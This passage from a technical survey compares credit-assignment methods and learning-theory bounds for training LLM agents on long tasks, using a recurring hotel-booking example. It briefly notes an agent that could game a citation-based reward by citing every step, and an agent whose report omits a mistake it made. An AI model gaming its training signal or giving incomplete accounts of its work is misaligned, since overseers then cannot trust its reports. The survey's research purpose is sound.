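| GRPO | Zhu and colleagues | 73.4% | 75.4% |
| GiGPO | Zhu and colleagues | 93.8% | 82.0% |
| GraphHCA | Zhu and colleagues | 96.9% | 82.4% |

Within each paper, all the step-level methods beat GRPO. They differ much less from each other, and on WebShop HCAPO and GraphHCA each beat GiGPO by a point or less. GRPO's WebShop result differs by nine points between the two papers, which is more than HCAPO's gain over GRPO. Most of the benefit seems to come from giving individual steps some credit, and less from how a method calculates it.

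### Mixing two kinds of credit

Credit for the whole attempt is crude, but it rests on every attempt at the task. Credit for a step is more specific, but it may rest on only two or three attempts that reached the same situation. Most methods add the two in fixed proportions. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method, GACA, that changes the proportions from step to step:

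$$A_k = (1 - \lambda_k)\,A^{\text{attempt}} + \lambda_k\,A^{\text{step}}_k, \qquad \lambda_k = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_k,\ 1)$$

Here $c_k$ measures how improbable the agent's response was under its own policy, relative to the average response in the same attempt. A response of average improbability gets a step weight of 0.75, and one at least twice as improbable gets a weight of 1. The idea is that an improbable response often marks a point where the agent could easily have done something else, and where the choice may have mattered. A small check supports the claim that the agent could easily have acted differently at these points. The researchers sampled 32 new responses at each of 64 decision points, and two responses led to different actions 18% of the time at the higher-scoring points and 10% at the lower-scoring ones.

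GACA's most useful experiment varies only how the two kinds of credit are mixed. The agent was a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld.

| Mixture | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Step credit only | 84.6% |
| Whole-attempt credit only | 85.9% |
| Adaptive weights, randomly reassigned to other steps | 88.5% |
| Best fixed mixture (half and half) | 93.1% |
| Adaptive weights | 96.9% |

Step credit alone did no better than whole-attempt credit alone, but an equal mixture of the two beat both by at least seven points. The adaptive weights added almost four more points. This last gain is less certain, because the main result comes from one trained model at its best checkpoint, tested on 128 tasks. The calculation takes less than a tenth of a second in an update that lasts about six minutes.

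GACA would help least with mistakes the agent makes confidently. If the hotel agent habitually drops filters, its policy gives that action a high probability, so the formula puts less weight on the step credit that might correct the habit.

### Letting the agent cite its important steps

Agents on long tasks can run out of room for the record of their steps, so some periodically replace it with a summary. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has the agent cite by number the steps that mattered most whenever it writes such a summary, and again at the end. The method then uses these citations to help divide credit among the steps.

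An agent could exploit this by citing everything, so the method checks each citation against other attempts at the same task. It matches similar steps, such as two searches that return many of the same documents, and multiplies the step's advantage by a weight:

- A cited step in a successful attempt gets extra credit.
- The extra credit is larger if at least two successful attempts cite a matching step and no failed attempt does.
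- The extra credit disappears if a failed attempt also cites a matching step.
- A cited step in a failed attempt gets a larger penalty if at least two failed attempts cite a matching step and no successful attempt does.

Steps that the agent doesn't cite keep the ordinary GRPO advantage.

Yin and colleagues tested this on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require many searches through a fixed collection of documents. A 32-billion-parameter model answered 47.0% correctly after training with Self-Credit, compared with 41.4% for the next-best method and 33.3% for GRPO. These scores are averages over three runs, but the test set had only 83 questions, so the lead over the next-best method is about five questions. The lead was larger with an 8-billion-parameter model, at 40.6% to 32.1%.

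Both the check against other attempts and the agent's citations helped the larger model. Its accuracy fell to 41.0% without the check, and to 38.6% when random steps replaced the citations. Removing only the heavier penalty for steps cited in repeated failures cut its accuracy to 34.9%. Without that penalty, the smaller model searched excessively and failed to commit to an answer.

The method assumes that steps contribute independently to the outcome, which is often untrue when one step limits what the next can do. It also depends on the agent recognising which steps mattered. In the hotel attempt, the agent's report left out the dropped filter. If the agent also failed to cite step 3, that mistake would get the same penalty as every other step.

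### Judges and written corrections

A model judge can process the whole record and identify which steps were wrong. In *SEAgent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained such a judge for agents that operate desktop software. It uses the screenshots from every step to classify the attempt as a success or failure, and it labels each action as correct or as leading to failure or a pointless loop. The judge is a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 860 evaluations written by GPT-4o.

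If an action was labelled correct, the agent then proposes several new actions and earns more reward the closer they are to the original, for example by clicking near the same place. If an action was labelled wrong, a separate penalty makes the agent less likely to repeat it.

Sun and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of five programs, including an image editor and a word processor, and the success rate rose from 11.3% to 32.2%. Two earlier methods reached 21.8%. They used the same judge but received only its overall verdict, which a learned critic divided among the steps. The comparison favours step labels, although the methods also differed in how they updated the agent.

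A label of "wrong" doesn't show what the agent should have done. Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, trained its Composer 2.5 model with written corrections placed at the faulty step. For step 3 of the hotel task, a correction might read, "No refundable room matches. Ask the user before changing a condition." With this text in its context, the model would probably assign a higher probability to asking. Developers can then train the model to assign a similar probability without the text. A correction can therefore teach an action the agent has never tried, unlike methods that only compare existing attempts. But the correction has to be right about both the step and the remedy, and Pisupati's group found that model judges' criticisms are often wrong.

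### Step labels and outcome verdicts compared

The best-known evidence for labelling steps by hand comes from mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of model-written solutions. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on whether the final answers were correct. They then used each reward model to pick the best of many solutions to each problem. The model trained on step labels picked a correct solution 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the model trained on final answers. They did not use either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions.

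The annotators in that study labelled each solution only up to its first mistake. This makes sense for a proof, where one false line usually invalidates the rest. But agents often recover from their errors, as most of the successful coding attempts described above did, and labels that stop at the first error would miss the recovery. Labelling every step is slow, and annotators need a rule for labelling competent steps that follow a mistake.

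*RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of feedback without human step labels. A model judges each step three times, scoring it +1 if it made progress and −1 if not. The step's reward is the outcome (+1 for success, −1 for failure) plus the average of these scores. The table shows the rewards when all three judgements agree.

| | Step judged good | Step judged bad |
|---|---|---|
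| Attempt succeeded | +2 | 0 |
| Attempt failed | 0 | −2 |

A good calendar entry in a failed hotel booking would get a reward of 0, and dropping the filter would get −2. The method then compares each step's reward with the rewards for the same-numbered step in other attempts at the task. This works less well once attempts diverge, because step 5 may be a payment in one attempt and a search in another.

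The step judge also learns during training which steps tend to lead to success, because it earns a reward when its score for a step agrees with the combined reward. The full system, which also adjusted the difficulty of the tasks, raised the agent's success rate on OSWorld computer-use tasks from 40.4% to 52.1% in the kinds of software the agent trained on and from 16.1% to 21.3% in other kinds. With the combined reward alone, the rates were 48.3% and 19.8%.

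Wang, Xie and colleagues then trained an agent on the improved judge's step scores alone, and it learned better than an agent trained only on outcomes. They call the outcomes "human-labeled", but people only wrote the scripts that checked the attempts and didn't judge each attempt themselves. The experiment suggests that step scores can give an agent more usable information than outcome labels do. It doesn't show that developers can do without outcome labels, because the judge had learned partly from them.

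These results and GACA's comparison support using both outcome verdicts and step scores. Outcome verdicts keep the training tied to what the user wanted, and step scores reduce the number of attempts in which good and bad steps get the same treatment. There is also a safety argument for process feedback, separate from its effect on how fast agents learn.

### What human verdicts would change

None of the experiments with agents described in this comparison trained them on people's verdicts about whole attempts.

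| Method | Extra information | Extra cost in training | Source of the outcome verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFUEL | A second continuation from the same point | One more continuation per comparison | Reward model |
| SWEET-RL | Reference solution | Training a critic | Hidden tests or image similarity |
| HCAPO | The successful outcome, added to the prompt | About 8% of training time | Rules built into the simulation |
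| GraphHCA | Other attempts that reached the same situation | Less than 0.1% of training time | Rules built into the simulation |
| GACA | As GraphHCA, plus the probability of each response | Less than 0.1% of training time | Rules built into the simulation |
| Self-Credit | The agent's citations | Writing and matching the citations | Automatic check of the answer |
| SEAgent | Labels for every step | Training and running a judge | The same judge |
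| RLAnything | Scores for every step | Training and running a judge | Checking scripts |

People's verdicts would be less consistent, and dividing the credit more finely can magnify their errors. If evaluators got one verdict in ten wrong at random in the 20 hotel attempts, the chance that asking appears to do worse than dropping the filter would rise from 18% to 23%. GraphHCA's standardised signal is just as strong when it points the wrong way. Its logarithm is also very sensitive to false passes. If four attempts go through a dead end and all fail, the method sets the chance of success there to its minimum of 0.01. If an evaluator mistakenly passes one of the four, the estimate rises to about 0.25.

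Self-Credit's rules are similarly fragile because a single failed attempt can cancel a step's extra credit. If the same useful step is cited in three successful attempts and evaluators wrongly reject 10% of successes, there is a 27% chance that at least one of the three will count as a failure. Developers could require more agreement before changing a weight, but they would then need more attempts at each task.

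REFUEL may be easier to adapt to human evaluators. It uses only the average difference between paired attempts, and random errors make that difference smaller but don't reverse it. Evaluators would also read the two attempts' shared beginning only once.

None of these calculations can correct systematic errors in the feedback, such as those made by evaluators who see only the confirmation page. HCAPO would look for the steps that led to the supposed success of a non-refundable booking, and GraphHCA would identify dropping the filter as a step that reliably leads to it. A critic given the user's conditions, or a judge that reads every step, might detect the problem, but only if it is accurate.

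In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the effect of training depended heavily on the judge. Before training, their agent completed 13.0% of tasks in a code editor. A GRPO update raised this to 34.8% with their own judge, but lowered it slightly, to 11.6%, with a weaker, general-purpose model as the judge. On a wider set of computer tasks, only about 27% of the attempts that the general-purpose model passed after seeing every screenshot had succeeded.

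## How much data whole-task feedback needs

The experiments above compare particular methods on particular tasks, while learning theory covers how many more attempts *any* method needs when evaluators give one score per trajectory instead of one per step. That number depends mainly on how the score combines the steps. If the score adds up the quality of each step, the number grows at a manageable rate as tasks get longer. If an attempt passes only when every step succeeds, the number can double with each extra step.

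### When the score is a sum

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, assume that each action in each situation has a hidden reward and that the learner sees only the total reward for the attempt. They chose this setup because a person asked to score every action might refuse or take too long.

The learner can still infer the step rewards from the totals. Suppose two hotel attempts differ only at step 3, where one asks the user and the other drops the filter. If the first scores 5 and the second scores 3, asking is worth 2 more than dropping the filter. With many varied and noisy attempts, least-squares regression finds the step rewards whose sums best fit the totals. A task with eight steps and two possible actions at each has 256 sequences but only 16 step rewards, so the learner doesn't have to try every sequence.

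Efroni and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, the total reward lost compared with the best policy. Over $K$ attempts, their algorithms' regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$, so four times as many attempts halve the average loss per attempt. The algorithms achieve this by deliberately trying actions whose rewards are still uncertain. An ordinary policy gradient doesn't do this, and Efroni and colleagues warn that the number of attempts it needs can grow exponentially with the horizon if good behaviour is hard to find. Such guarantees therefore don't automatically apply to GRPO.

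In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022) replace the total with one pass-or-fail verdict. They assume that the chance of a pass is $\sigma(w \cdot \phi(\tau))$, where $\phi(\tau)$ is a list of numbers describing the trajectory and $w$ is a list of unknown weights. The regret bound again grows with the square root of the number of attempts, but it also contains a factor that can grow exponentially with the size of the weights.

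The sigmoid is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Raising an attempt's underlying score from 0 to 1 lifts its chance of passing from 50% to 73%. Raising it from 5 to 6 lifts the chance only from 99.3% to 99.8%, a change that takes far more verdicts to detect.

Chatterji and colleagues note that with a pass-or-fail goal, the best action may depend on the whole history and not just on the current situation. For example, an agent should play safe if the attempt has gone well so far, but may need to gamble if it has gone badly.

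### Whether old attempts cover new behaviour

Those algorithms choose what to try, but developers often have only a fixed set of attempts by an older agent. The result then depends on *coverage*, meaning whether the data include the situations the new policy will meet and the actions it will take. If the old agent never asked at step 3, collecting more of its attempts won't show how much asking there would have helped.

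Theorists measure coverage with a ratio:

$$C = \max_{k,\,x,\,u} \frac{d^{\text{new}}_k(x, u)}{d^{\text{old}}_k(x, u)}$$

Here $d_k(x,u)$ is the probability that an attempt reaches situation $x$ at step $k$ and takes action $u$ there. Suppose both agents always reach the choice at step 3. If the old agent asked once in 20 attempts and the new one always asks, the ratio for asking at that step is 20. A larger $C$ means worse coverage.

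The same ratio for a whole trajectory is often enormous. Suppose the old agent picked one of two actions at random at each of eight steps, and the new policy always picks the action the old agent took. The ratio is 2 at each step but $2^8 = 256$ for the trajectory. With 50 steps, it exceeds $10^{15}$.

Because an outcome score describes a whole trajectory, one might expect learning from it to require trajectory coverage. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that step-level coverage is enough when the score is a sum. Their method splits the scored attempts into two halves. It uses the first half to estimate step rewards by least squares:

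$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \sum_{i} \Big( \sum_{k=1}^{H} r(x_{i,k}, u_{i,k}) - R_i \Big)^2$$

where $R_i$ is the score of attempt $i$. It then fills in the missing step rewards in the second half and hands the result to any algorithm that learns from step rewards.

With total scores between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's estimated average score is, up to a constant, at most

$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(M/\delta)}{n}}$$

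where $n$ is the number of scored attempts, $M$ the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ the chance that the guarantee fails. To keep this bound fixed, $n$ has to grow with $H^3$, so a task twice as long may need eight times as many attempts. That is expensive but far from exponential.

It isn't obvious why step-level coverage is enough, because errors in the estimated rewards might cancel out. For example, the estimates could be 0.3 too high before the payment and 0.3 too low after it, which would leave the total correct for every task in the existing data. The estimated total would then be wrong for a new policy that combined the steps differently.

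The proof rules this out for situations that the old agent often reached. Suppose several routes lead to the same booking page and what follows depends only on the page. The data then contain many combinations of routes to the page and endings after it. If the error differed between routes, the same ending could not cancel it for all of them, and some totals in the old data would be wrong. So the error up to that page must be nearly the same on every route, and so must the error after it. The new policy can visit poorly understood situations at most $C$ times as often as the old one did, which keeps its total error small.

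The argument holds only if an agent can reach the same situation by different routes. A language model chooses each token based on all the text so far, so it can reach each situation by only one route. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that step-level coverage then reduces to trajectory coverage. The same is true for an agent that reads its full log, unless developers can treat different logs as equivalent, for instance when they end on the same page and the agent has learned the same facts.

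Jia and colleagues also examine methods that estimate step rewards by restarting from intermediate points. They prove that using each action's advantage over any fixed policy as its reward leads to the same best policy as the original rewards. Using the average final score after each action can lead to a worse policy, because adding up those averages counts later rewards again at every earlier step. The advantage avoids this because it measures only what each action changes.

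### Exploring with one score per attempt

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that collects its own data. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best average score, their algorithm needs roughly $C_{\text{cov}} H^3 / \varepsilon^2$ attempts, multiplied by a term for the complexity of the candidate functions. $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the best coverage that a single dataset could give of all the policies under consideration. The guarantee requires that the candidate functions include the true rewards and the best policy's values, and that they can represent the result of looking one step ahead from any candidate. Under these conditions, learning from outcome scores takes only about $H$ times as many attempts as learning from step scores.

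The algorithm has to estimate rewards and plan exploration together, because fitting the rewards first and then exploring can fail. Chen and colleagues show this with a two-step task. The first step gives the same reward whatever the agent does. In the second step, the agent chooses between actions A and B.

| | Step 1 | Step 2, action A | Step 2, action B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
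| False rewards | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Both sets of rewards predict a total of 0.39 if the agent chooses B. Suppose the agent has only chosen B and the regression happens to produce the false rewards. B then looks better than A, so the agent keeps choosing it, gets 0.39 as predicted and never discovers that A would bring 0.40. More attempts at B don't help, because the false rewards predict their results correctly.

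The joint method avoids the trap by considering all the explanations that fit the data and acting on the most promising one. Under the true rewards, action A earns 0.40, so the agent tries it, and the resulting total shows that the false rewards are wrong. The hotel agent would face an equivalent trap if its reward model slightly undervalued questions and was fitted to attempts in which the agent never asked one.

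In another two-step problem, even the best method needs exponentially many attempts. The agent has to guess a hidden direction in $d$-dimensional space from a list whose length grows exponentially with $d$. As the guess gets closer to the target, the first step's reward rises and the second step's falls by the same amount. So the average total is 0.67 for every wrong guess, however close it is, and in one version it is 0.78 for the right one.

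With step scores, the agent can tell after each guess whether it is getting closer, and about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts suffice. If it sees only totals, it learns nothing from a wrong guess except that it was wrong, so it has to work through the list. This doesn't contradict the positive result of Chen and colleagues, because each guess leads to a different situation and $C_{\text{cov}}$ therefore also grows exponentially. The example shows that step scores can guide a search even when only the total matters in the end.

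### The price of a noisy total

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more exactly how much fixed data is needed. With one score per trajectory, about $H^4 C/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories are enough, and in the worst case every method needs at least on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$. The known minimum with step rewards is on the order of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, so having only a single score increases the data needed by a factor of about $H$. Ren and Xie let total scores range from 0 to $H$, so their exponents aren't directly comparable with those of Jia's group.

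Their worst case resembles a task with a pass-or-fail verdict. Each step offers two actions whose average rewards differ by $\Delta$, and the chance of a pass equals the average reward of the steps. Choosing the better action at one step raises that chance by only $\Delta/H$. With $\Delta = 0.2$, the rule of thumb used earlier gives about 3,200 attempts per option for an eight-step task and 125,000 for a 50-step task. If the evaluator judged the step itself, 48 attempts per option would be enough.

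*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) finds a gap of similar size in a different problem, training verifiers to check chains of reasoning. In theory, the gap between outcome and step labels grows as $n/\log n$ for chains of $n$ steps. In an experiment with 20-step chains, the ratio was 6.7.

### When every step has to succeed

In all these results, a good step can make up for a bad one. Ren and Xie also consider verdicts that pass an attempt only if every step succeeds:

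$$R(\tau) = \prod_{k=1}^{H} r_k, \qquad r_k \in \{0, 1\}$$

They prove that any method learning from $n$ such verdicts can fall short of the best policy's success rate by at least $\tfrac{1}{4}(1 - n \cdot 2^{1-H})$ on average. Getting the shortfall below one eighth can therefore take at least $2^{H-2}$ attempts, which is 64 for eight steps, about 262,000 for 20 and about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ for 50. The bound holds even when the environment is fully predictable and step-level coverage is good ($C \le 2$).

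Suppose an agent attempts an eight-step task by choosing at random between one right and one wrong action at each step. On average, only one attempt in 256 gets every step right. All the others are marked as failures, whether they have seven correct steps or none. If each step were scored separately, a few attempts would be enough to identify the right action at every step.

A strict human verdict works in much the same way. The hotel user wants a room that is near the venue, affordable and refundable, and also wants the booking in the calendar. In the phone study described earlier, an attempt passed only if it met five requirements. But agents in training don't start by choosing at random. The table shows the average number of attempts needed for one success if every step has to be right and each is right independently with the same probability.

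| Steps | 50% right at each step | 90% right | 99% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 8.2 | 1.2 |
| 50 | about $10^{15}$ | 194 | 1.7 |
| 100 | about $10^{30}$ | about 38,000 | 2.7 |

A capable agent succeeds often enough to learn, but the exponential barrier matters when tasks are well beyond its current ability. Real tasks are also more forgiving than the theorem's, because agents often recover from their errors.

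Ren and Xie identify conditions under which other non-additive verdicts can still be learned. One condition is that different step rewards must produce noticeably different verdicts. They measure this by the largest possible ratio of the squared differences in step rewards to the squared differences in the verdicts those rewards predict. In the random eight-step example, this ratio is at least 128, and it doubles with each additional step.

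Scoring progress instead would avoid the barrier, but it would train the agent for a different goal. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) describes a 100-step process in which each step is correct 99% of the time. It scores 99 out of 100 on average, yet all the steps are correct in only 37% of attempts. Emadi proposes first scoring the number of correct steps, which is easier to learn from, and shifting towards requiring every step to be correct as the agent improves. The phone study shows why this shift matters, since about half of the attempts with high progress scores failed the full test.

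### Checking only some of the steps

Between one verdict per attempt and one per step, evaluators could judge a few sections of each attempt. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, analyse attempts divided into $m$ equal segments. If evaluators give each segment a numerical total, extra segments hardly help. If they give pass-or-fail verdicts, the bound on regret contains the factor

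$$\exp\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible step reward. For eight steps and $r_{\max} = 1$, this is about 55 with one verdict, 7.4 with two and 2.7 with four. A matching lower bound shows that the exponential dependence is unavoidable.

The cause is again the flat ends of the sigmoid. A long segment can accumulate such a high or low score that its verdict is almost certain, whatever the agent did at any one step. Comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model have the same problem. Jia's group and Ren and Xie both extend their results to comparisons. The extended results have the same basic dependence on the horizon, but with an added factor that grows exponentially with the range of total scores.

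Numerical totals don't have this problem in Du and colleagues' analysis because the noise in a total is the sum of the noise in its steps. The scores in Ren and Xie's worst case are much noisier, jumping between 0 and $H$, which probably explains why they find a larger increase in the data needed. Splitting the attempt helps more if evaluators can give only a pass or a fail. But evaluators must be able to judge each segment on its own, and the last four steps of the hotel attempt look faultless.

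Emadi asks how far back from a verdict one can tell a good step from a bad one. Suppose that at each step an attempt that is on track has a 2.5% chance of going off track, and one that is off track has the same chance of recovering. Evidence about an early step then fades, because good and bad beginnings increasingly lead to the same situations. Emadi describes the fading by $\eta$, the largest share of a statistical difference that can survive one step, which is about 0.9 here. With $n$ verdicts, the furthest step that one can evaluate lies about

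$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

steps before the outcome. In this formula, $\Delta^2$ measures how differently the good and bad versions of the step leave the situation immediately afterwards. With $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.9$, a million verdicts reach back about 110 steps and a thousand about 44. If $\eta$ is 0.7, a million reach back only 32.

Repeating attempts from the same starting point adds only limited information. If the outcomes have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, then no matter how many attempts are made, they give no more information than ten independent ones.

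An intermediate check leaves fewer steps between an action and the next feedback. Emadi shows that evenly spaced checks are best if evidence about an action fades at the same rate throughout the task. Otherwise, evaluators should check more often where it fades faster. To keep the number of attempts needed from growing exponentially with the task's length $H$, the number of checks has to grow at least in proportion to $H/\log H$, almost as fast as $H$ itself.

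These limits apply less widely than the formula may suggest. Delay alone doesn't make evidence fade. For example, once the hotel agent has paid for a non-refundable room, the mistake persists to the end. Where evidence has faded, the early choice also has little effect on success, although many small effects can add up. Emadi's bound covers only tests that rely solely on the final verdicts. A method that recognises recurring situations, as GraphHCA does, can connect several short comparisons instead of making one long one.

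### Assumptions that human verdicts break

Human verdicts on agents probably violate all three of the main assumptions behind the positive results.

The first assumption is that the reward is additive, meaning that the reward for the whole task is the sum of the rewards for its steps. Some verdicts don't fit this assumption. For example, a booking's good location doesn't compensate a user who has to cancel and can't get the money back. Ren and Xie's results for other kinds of verdict require the learner to know the rule that combines the steps, but evaluators rarely state such a rule, and two evaluators may apply different ones.

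Old data may also cover too few of the situations an agent will face, because two long attempts almost never follow the same steps and websites change between attempts. It may contain no examples of the behaviour that developers most want to teach, such as asking the user before dropping one of their conditions. Collecting new attempts with the current agent helps only if the agent sometimes tries that behaviour.

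The third assumption is that labels are unbiased, meaning that the average verdict on a trajectory equals its true score. Labels from evaluators who see only the confirmation page violate this assumption, and least squares would then assign a high reward to dropping the filter.

Random errors in evaluators' verdicts usually just slow learning down, but they do great damage when success is rare. In the eight-step example, with one real success in 256 attempts, evaluators who get 10% of verdicts wrong would pass about 28 failures for every success they recognise.

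## Training the decisions to ask, delegate or stop

Training an agent on long tasks takes many verdicts, partly because each verdict covers so many actions. Most of these actions are routine, such as filling in a form, and current models often do them well. Less often, the agent must decide how to proceed, for example whether to ask the user, hand work to another model or stop. Developers can train only these decisions on outcome verdicts and leave the rest of the agent unchanged.

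### A policy over ways to proceed

Sutton, Precup and Singh supplied the standard mathematics in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999). An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the usual model of an agent that acts one step at a time. They added *options*, which are ways of behaving that can last several steps. An option has three parts:

$$o = (I_o, \pi_o, \beta_o)$$

$I_o$ is the set of situations in which the agent may start the option, $\pi_o$ is the policy that picks actions while the option runs, and $\beta_o(x)$ is the probability that the option ends when the agent reaches situation $x$.

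A meta-policy $\mu(o \mid x)$ gives the probability of choosing each option in situation $x$. When the chosen option ends, the meta-policy chooses again. The hotel agent's options might be to search, book, ask the user, delegate and stop. Asking would begin when the agent writes a question and end when the user replies.

If the only reward is a final verdict $R$, an option's value and advantage have the same form as a single action's:

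$$Q(x, o) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid x, o], \qquad A(x, o) = Q(x, o) - \sum_{o'} \mu(o' \mid x)\, Q(x, o')$$

Both depend on everything that happens afterwards, including mistakes made while the option runs.

Meta-reinforcement learning trains a model to adapt across repeated attempts at the same task. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2026), an agent gets up to three attempts and writes a reflection after each failure. The reward for its early actions includes success in later attempts, discounted by a factor of 0.6 per attempt. On the game Minesweeper, this agent solved 44.1% of boards at the first attempt and 74.4% within three, while the best conventionally trained agent solved 52.0% and 55.1%. The meta-trained agent had learned to give up some early success for information. A meta-policy instead makes its choices within a single attempt. The hotel agent needs this because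 it shouldn't pay for one wrong room to learn how to book the next.

### Fewer choices share the verdict

In the hotel attempt, suppose the opening search is fixed. The first decision comes before step 3, when the agent can ask the user or go on with fewer conditions. Going on lasts from step 3 to step 7. The agent then decides whether to check the booking or stop and report. The eight actions therefore contain two decisions about how to proceed, and the policy gradient needs only two terms:

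$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[ A \sum_{j=1}^{2} \nabla \log \mu(o_j \mid x_j) \Big]$$

A failed booking no longer makes a correct calendar entry less likely, because training doesn't touch the policy that writes calendar entries.

With two choices each time, two decisions can combine in four ways, compared with 256 for eight actions. An agent choosing at random would get both decisions right in one attempt out of four. Testing two decisions instead of eight steps would also lower the chance of at least one false alarm from 31% to 9%, if none of them had any effect.

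The effect of each decision doesn't get larger, though, so comparing asking with dropping the filter would still take the 48 attempts per option calculated earlier. The saving comes from evaluating fewer other choices, and it depends on the remaining actions being good enough to leave unchanged.

### Good decisions and bad execution

Training on outcome verdicts can also penalize a good decision for a later mistake. Suppose asking the user identifies a suitable room 90% of the time, while dropping the filter leads to one by chance 40% of the time. If the agent then completes 90% of its bookings correctly, asking succeeds 81% of the time and dropping the filter 36%. But the user's answer may set a new price limit. If the agent applies the limit and completes the booking correctly only 40% of the time, asking also succeeds 36% of the time, and training the meta-policy on the verdicts won't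 favor asking over dropping the filter.

The estimate is right for that agent, because its questions don't lead to more good bookings. The estimate becomes wrong once the agent learns to apply the new limit. A developer who concluded from the verdicts that questions are useless would try to fix the wrong part of the system.

Execution errors that affect every option equally do less damage, but they slow learning. With perfect execution, the success rates in this example would be 90% and 40%, and the agent would need about five attempts per option to detect the difference. If it spoiled half of its bookings under either option, the rates would be 45% and 20%, and it would need about 26 attempts per option.

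One remedy is to carry out the same decision several times. Xiong, Song and colleagues (2025) did this in *MPO* with a planner that makes one decision per attempt. It writes a short plan, such as finding a CD, picking it up, going to the lamp and using the lamp to look at the CD. A separate agent then carries out the plan. For each training task, the planner wrote five plans and the agent tried each one five times. The researchers scored each plan by the agent's average completion rate, then used DPO to train the planner to prefer the best plan to the worst.

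The plans raised the average reward of an 8-billion-parameter Llama agent across simulated household tasks and science experiments from 35.3 to 53.6 out of 100. They also raised GPT-4o's average from 69.6 to 79.4, although all the training attempts came from the Llama agent. So the planner had not just learned to work around the Llama agent's weaknesses.

Five attempts per plan still give a noisy estimate of each plan's success rate. If all five plans were equally good and the agent succeeded half the time with each, the highest and lowest measured success rates would differ by about 50 percentage points on average, and DPO would learn from a preference that was due to chance. The results suggest that such errors largely averaged out over thousands of tasks.

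Xiong, Song and colleagues chose not to use human preferences between plans, both because of the cost and because they argue that the plans people prefer may not suit the agent or its environment. However, people did review the GPT-4o plans that the planner first learned from, and corrected the faulty ones.

*E3-Orch* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses branching to train an orchestrator, a model that divides up a task and assigns the parts to other models. The orchestrator chooses the next milestone, then writes a plan for reaching it. Like REFUEL, the method returns to an earlier decision and generates new continuations from there. When it branches at a plan, it keeps the milestone fixed, which helps distinguish a poor milestone from a poor plan.

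The table shows what happened when they replaced the branching with independent attempts.

| Tasks | With branching | Independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 52.3% | 48.8% |
| Household tasks and shopping | 66.5% | 62.3% |
| Research questions | 14.2% | 10.0% |

Their reward also accounts for the small number of continuations used to evaluate a decision. It is the probability that the decision's success rate exceeds that of a hypothetical decision that failed every time in the same number of attempts. One success in one attempt earns 0.83, two in four earn 0.92, and four in four earn 0.996. A decision that succeeded in half of its four attempts therefore earns more than one that succeeded in its only attempt, because the reward measures how strong the evidence is that a decision can work rather than how often it works. Even so, using the plain average instead lowered performance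 by 1.7 to 3.3 points.

### What a question or a wrong booking costs

An agent can't learn when to stop from a pass-or-fail verdict. If the hotel agent honestly reports that it found no refundable room, it scores 0, the same as if it had paid for the wrong one, so continuing scores higher on average whenever it has any chance of passing.

To make stopping worthwhile, evaluators need to distinguish a harmless stop from a harmful failure. If a success earns 1, a stop earns 0 and a wrong booking costs $c$, an agent with a chance $p$ of success should go on only if

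$$p - c(1 - p) > 0, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

If a wrong booking is three times as bad as a correct one is good, the agent should go on only when its chance of success exceeds 75%.

The reward should also include a penalty for each question the agent asks. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, a question with penalty $q$ is worth asking only if it raises the chance of success by more than $q$. An agent may ask too often if the penalty is too small, as Cursor's Composer did, and will guess if it is too large.

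### Choosing which model does the work

When agents delegate to other models, developers can measure how much money and time this takes. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator that chooses at each turn among tools such as web search, specialised models for code or maths, and large general models such as GPT-5. The orchestrator can take up to 50 turns.

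A failed attempt gets a reward of 0, and a successful one gets the sum of its correctness, cost, speed and use of each tool, weighted by the user's preferences. Each quantity is first rescaled from 0 to 1 within a group of attempts at the same task. With a weight of 1 on correctness and 0.5 on low cost, a successful attempt gets 1.5 if it is the cheapest in its group and 1 if it is the most expensive. If every attempt succeeds, the correctness term drops out and the orchestrator learns only from cost, speed and tool use. GRPO then updates the model from these rewards.

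The table compares the trained orchestrator with GPT-5 on expert-level exam questions (Humanity's Last Exam), factual questions (FRAMES) and customer-service tasks (τ²-Bench). The cost is an average over the first two.

| System | Exam questions | Factual questions | Customer service | Cost in US cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained orchestrator | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2 |
| GPT-5 with basic tools | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 30.2 |
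| GPT-5 with the same tools and models | 21.2% | 57.5% | 62.3% | 17.8 |

The last row shows how much delegation decisions matter. GPT-5 did worse when it could delegate, which Su and colleagues attribute to its passing most of the work to the weaker GPT-5-mini. The much smaller orchestrator used the same helpers more effectively.

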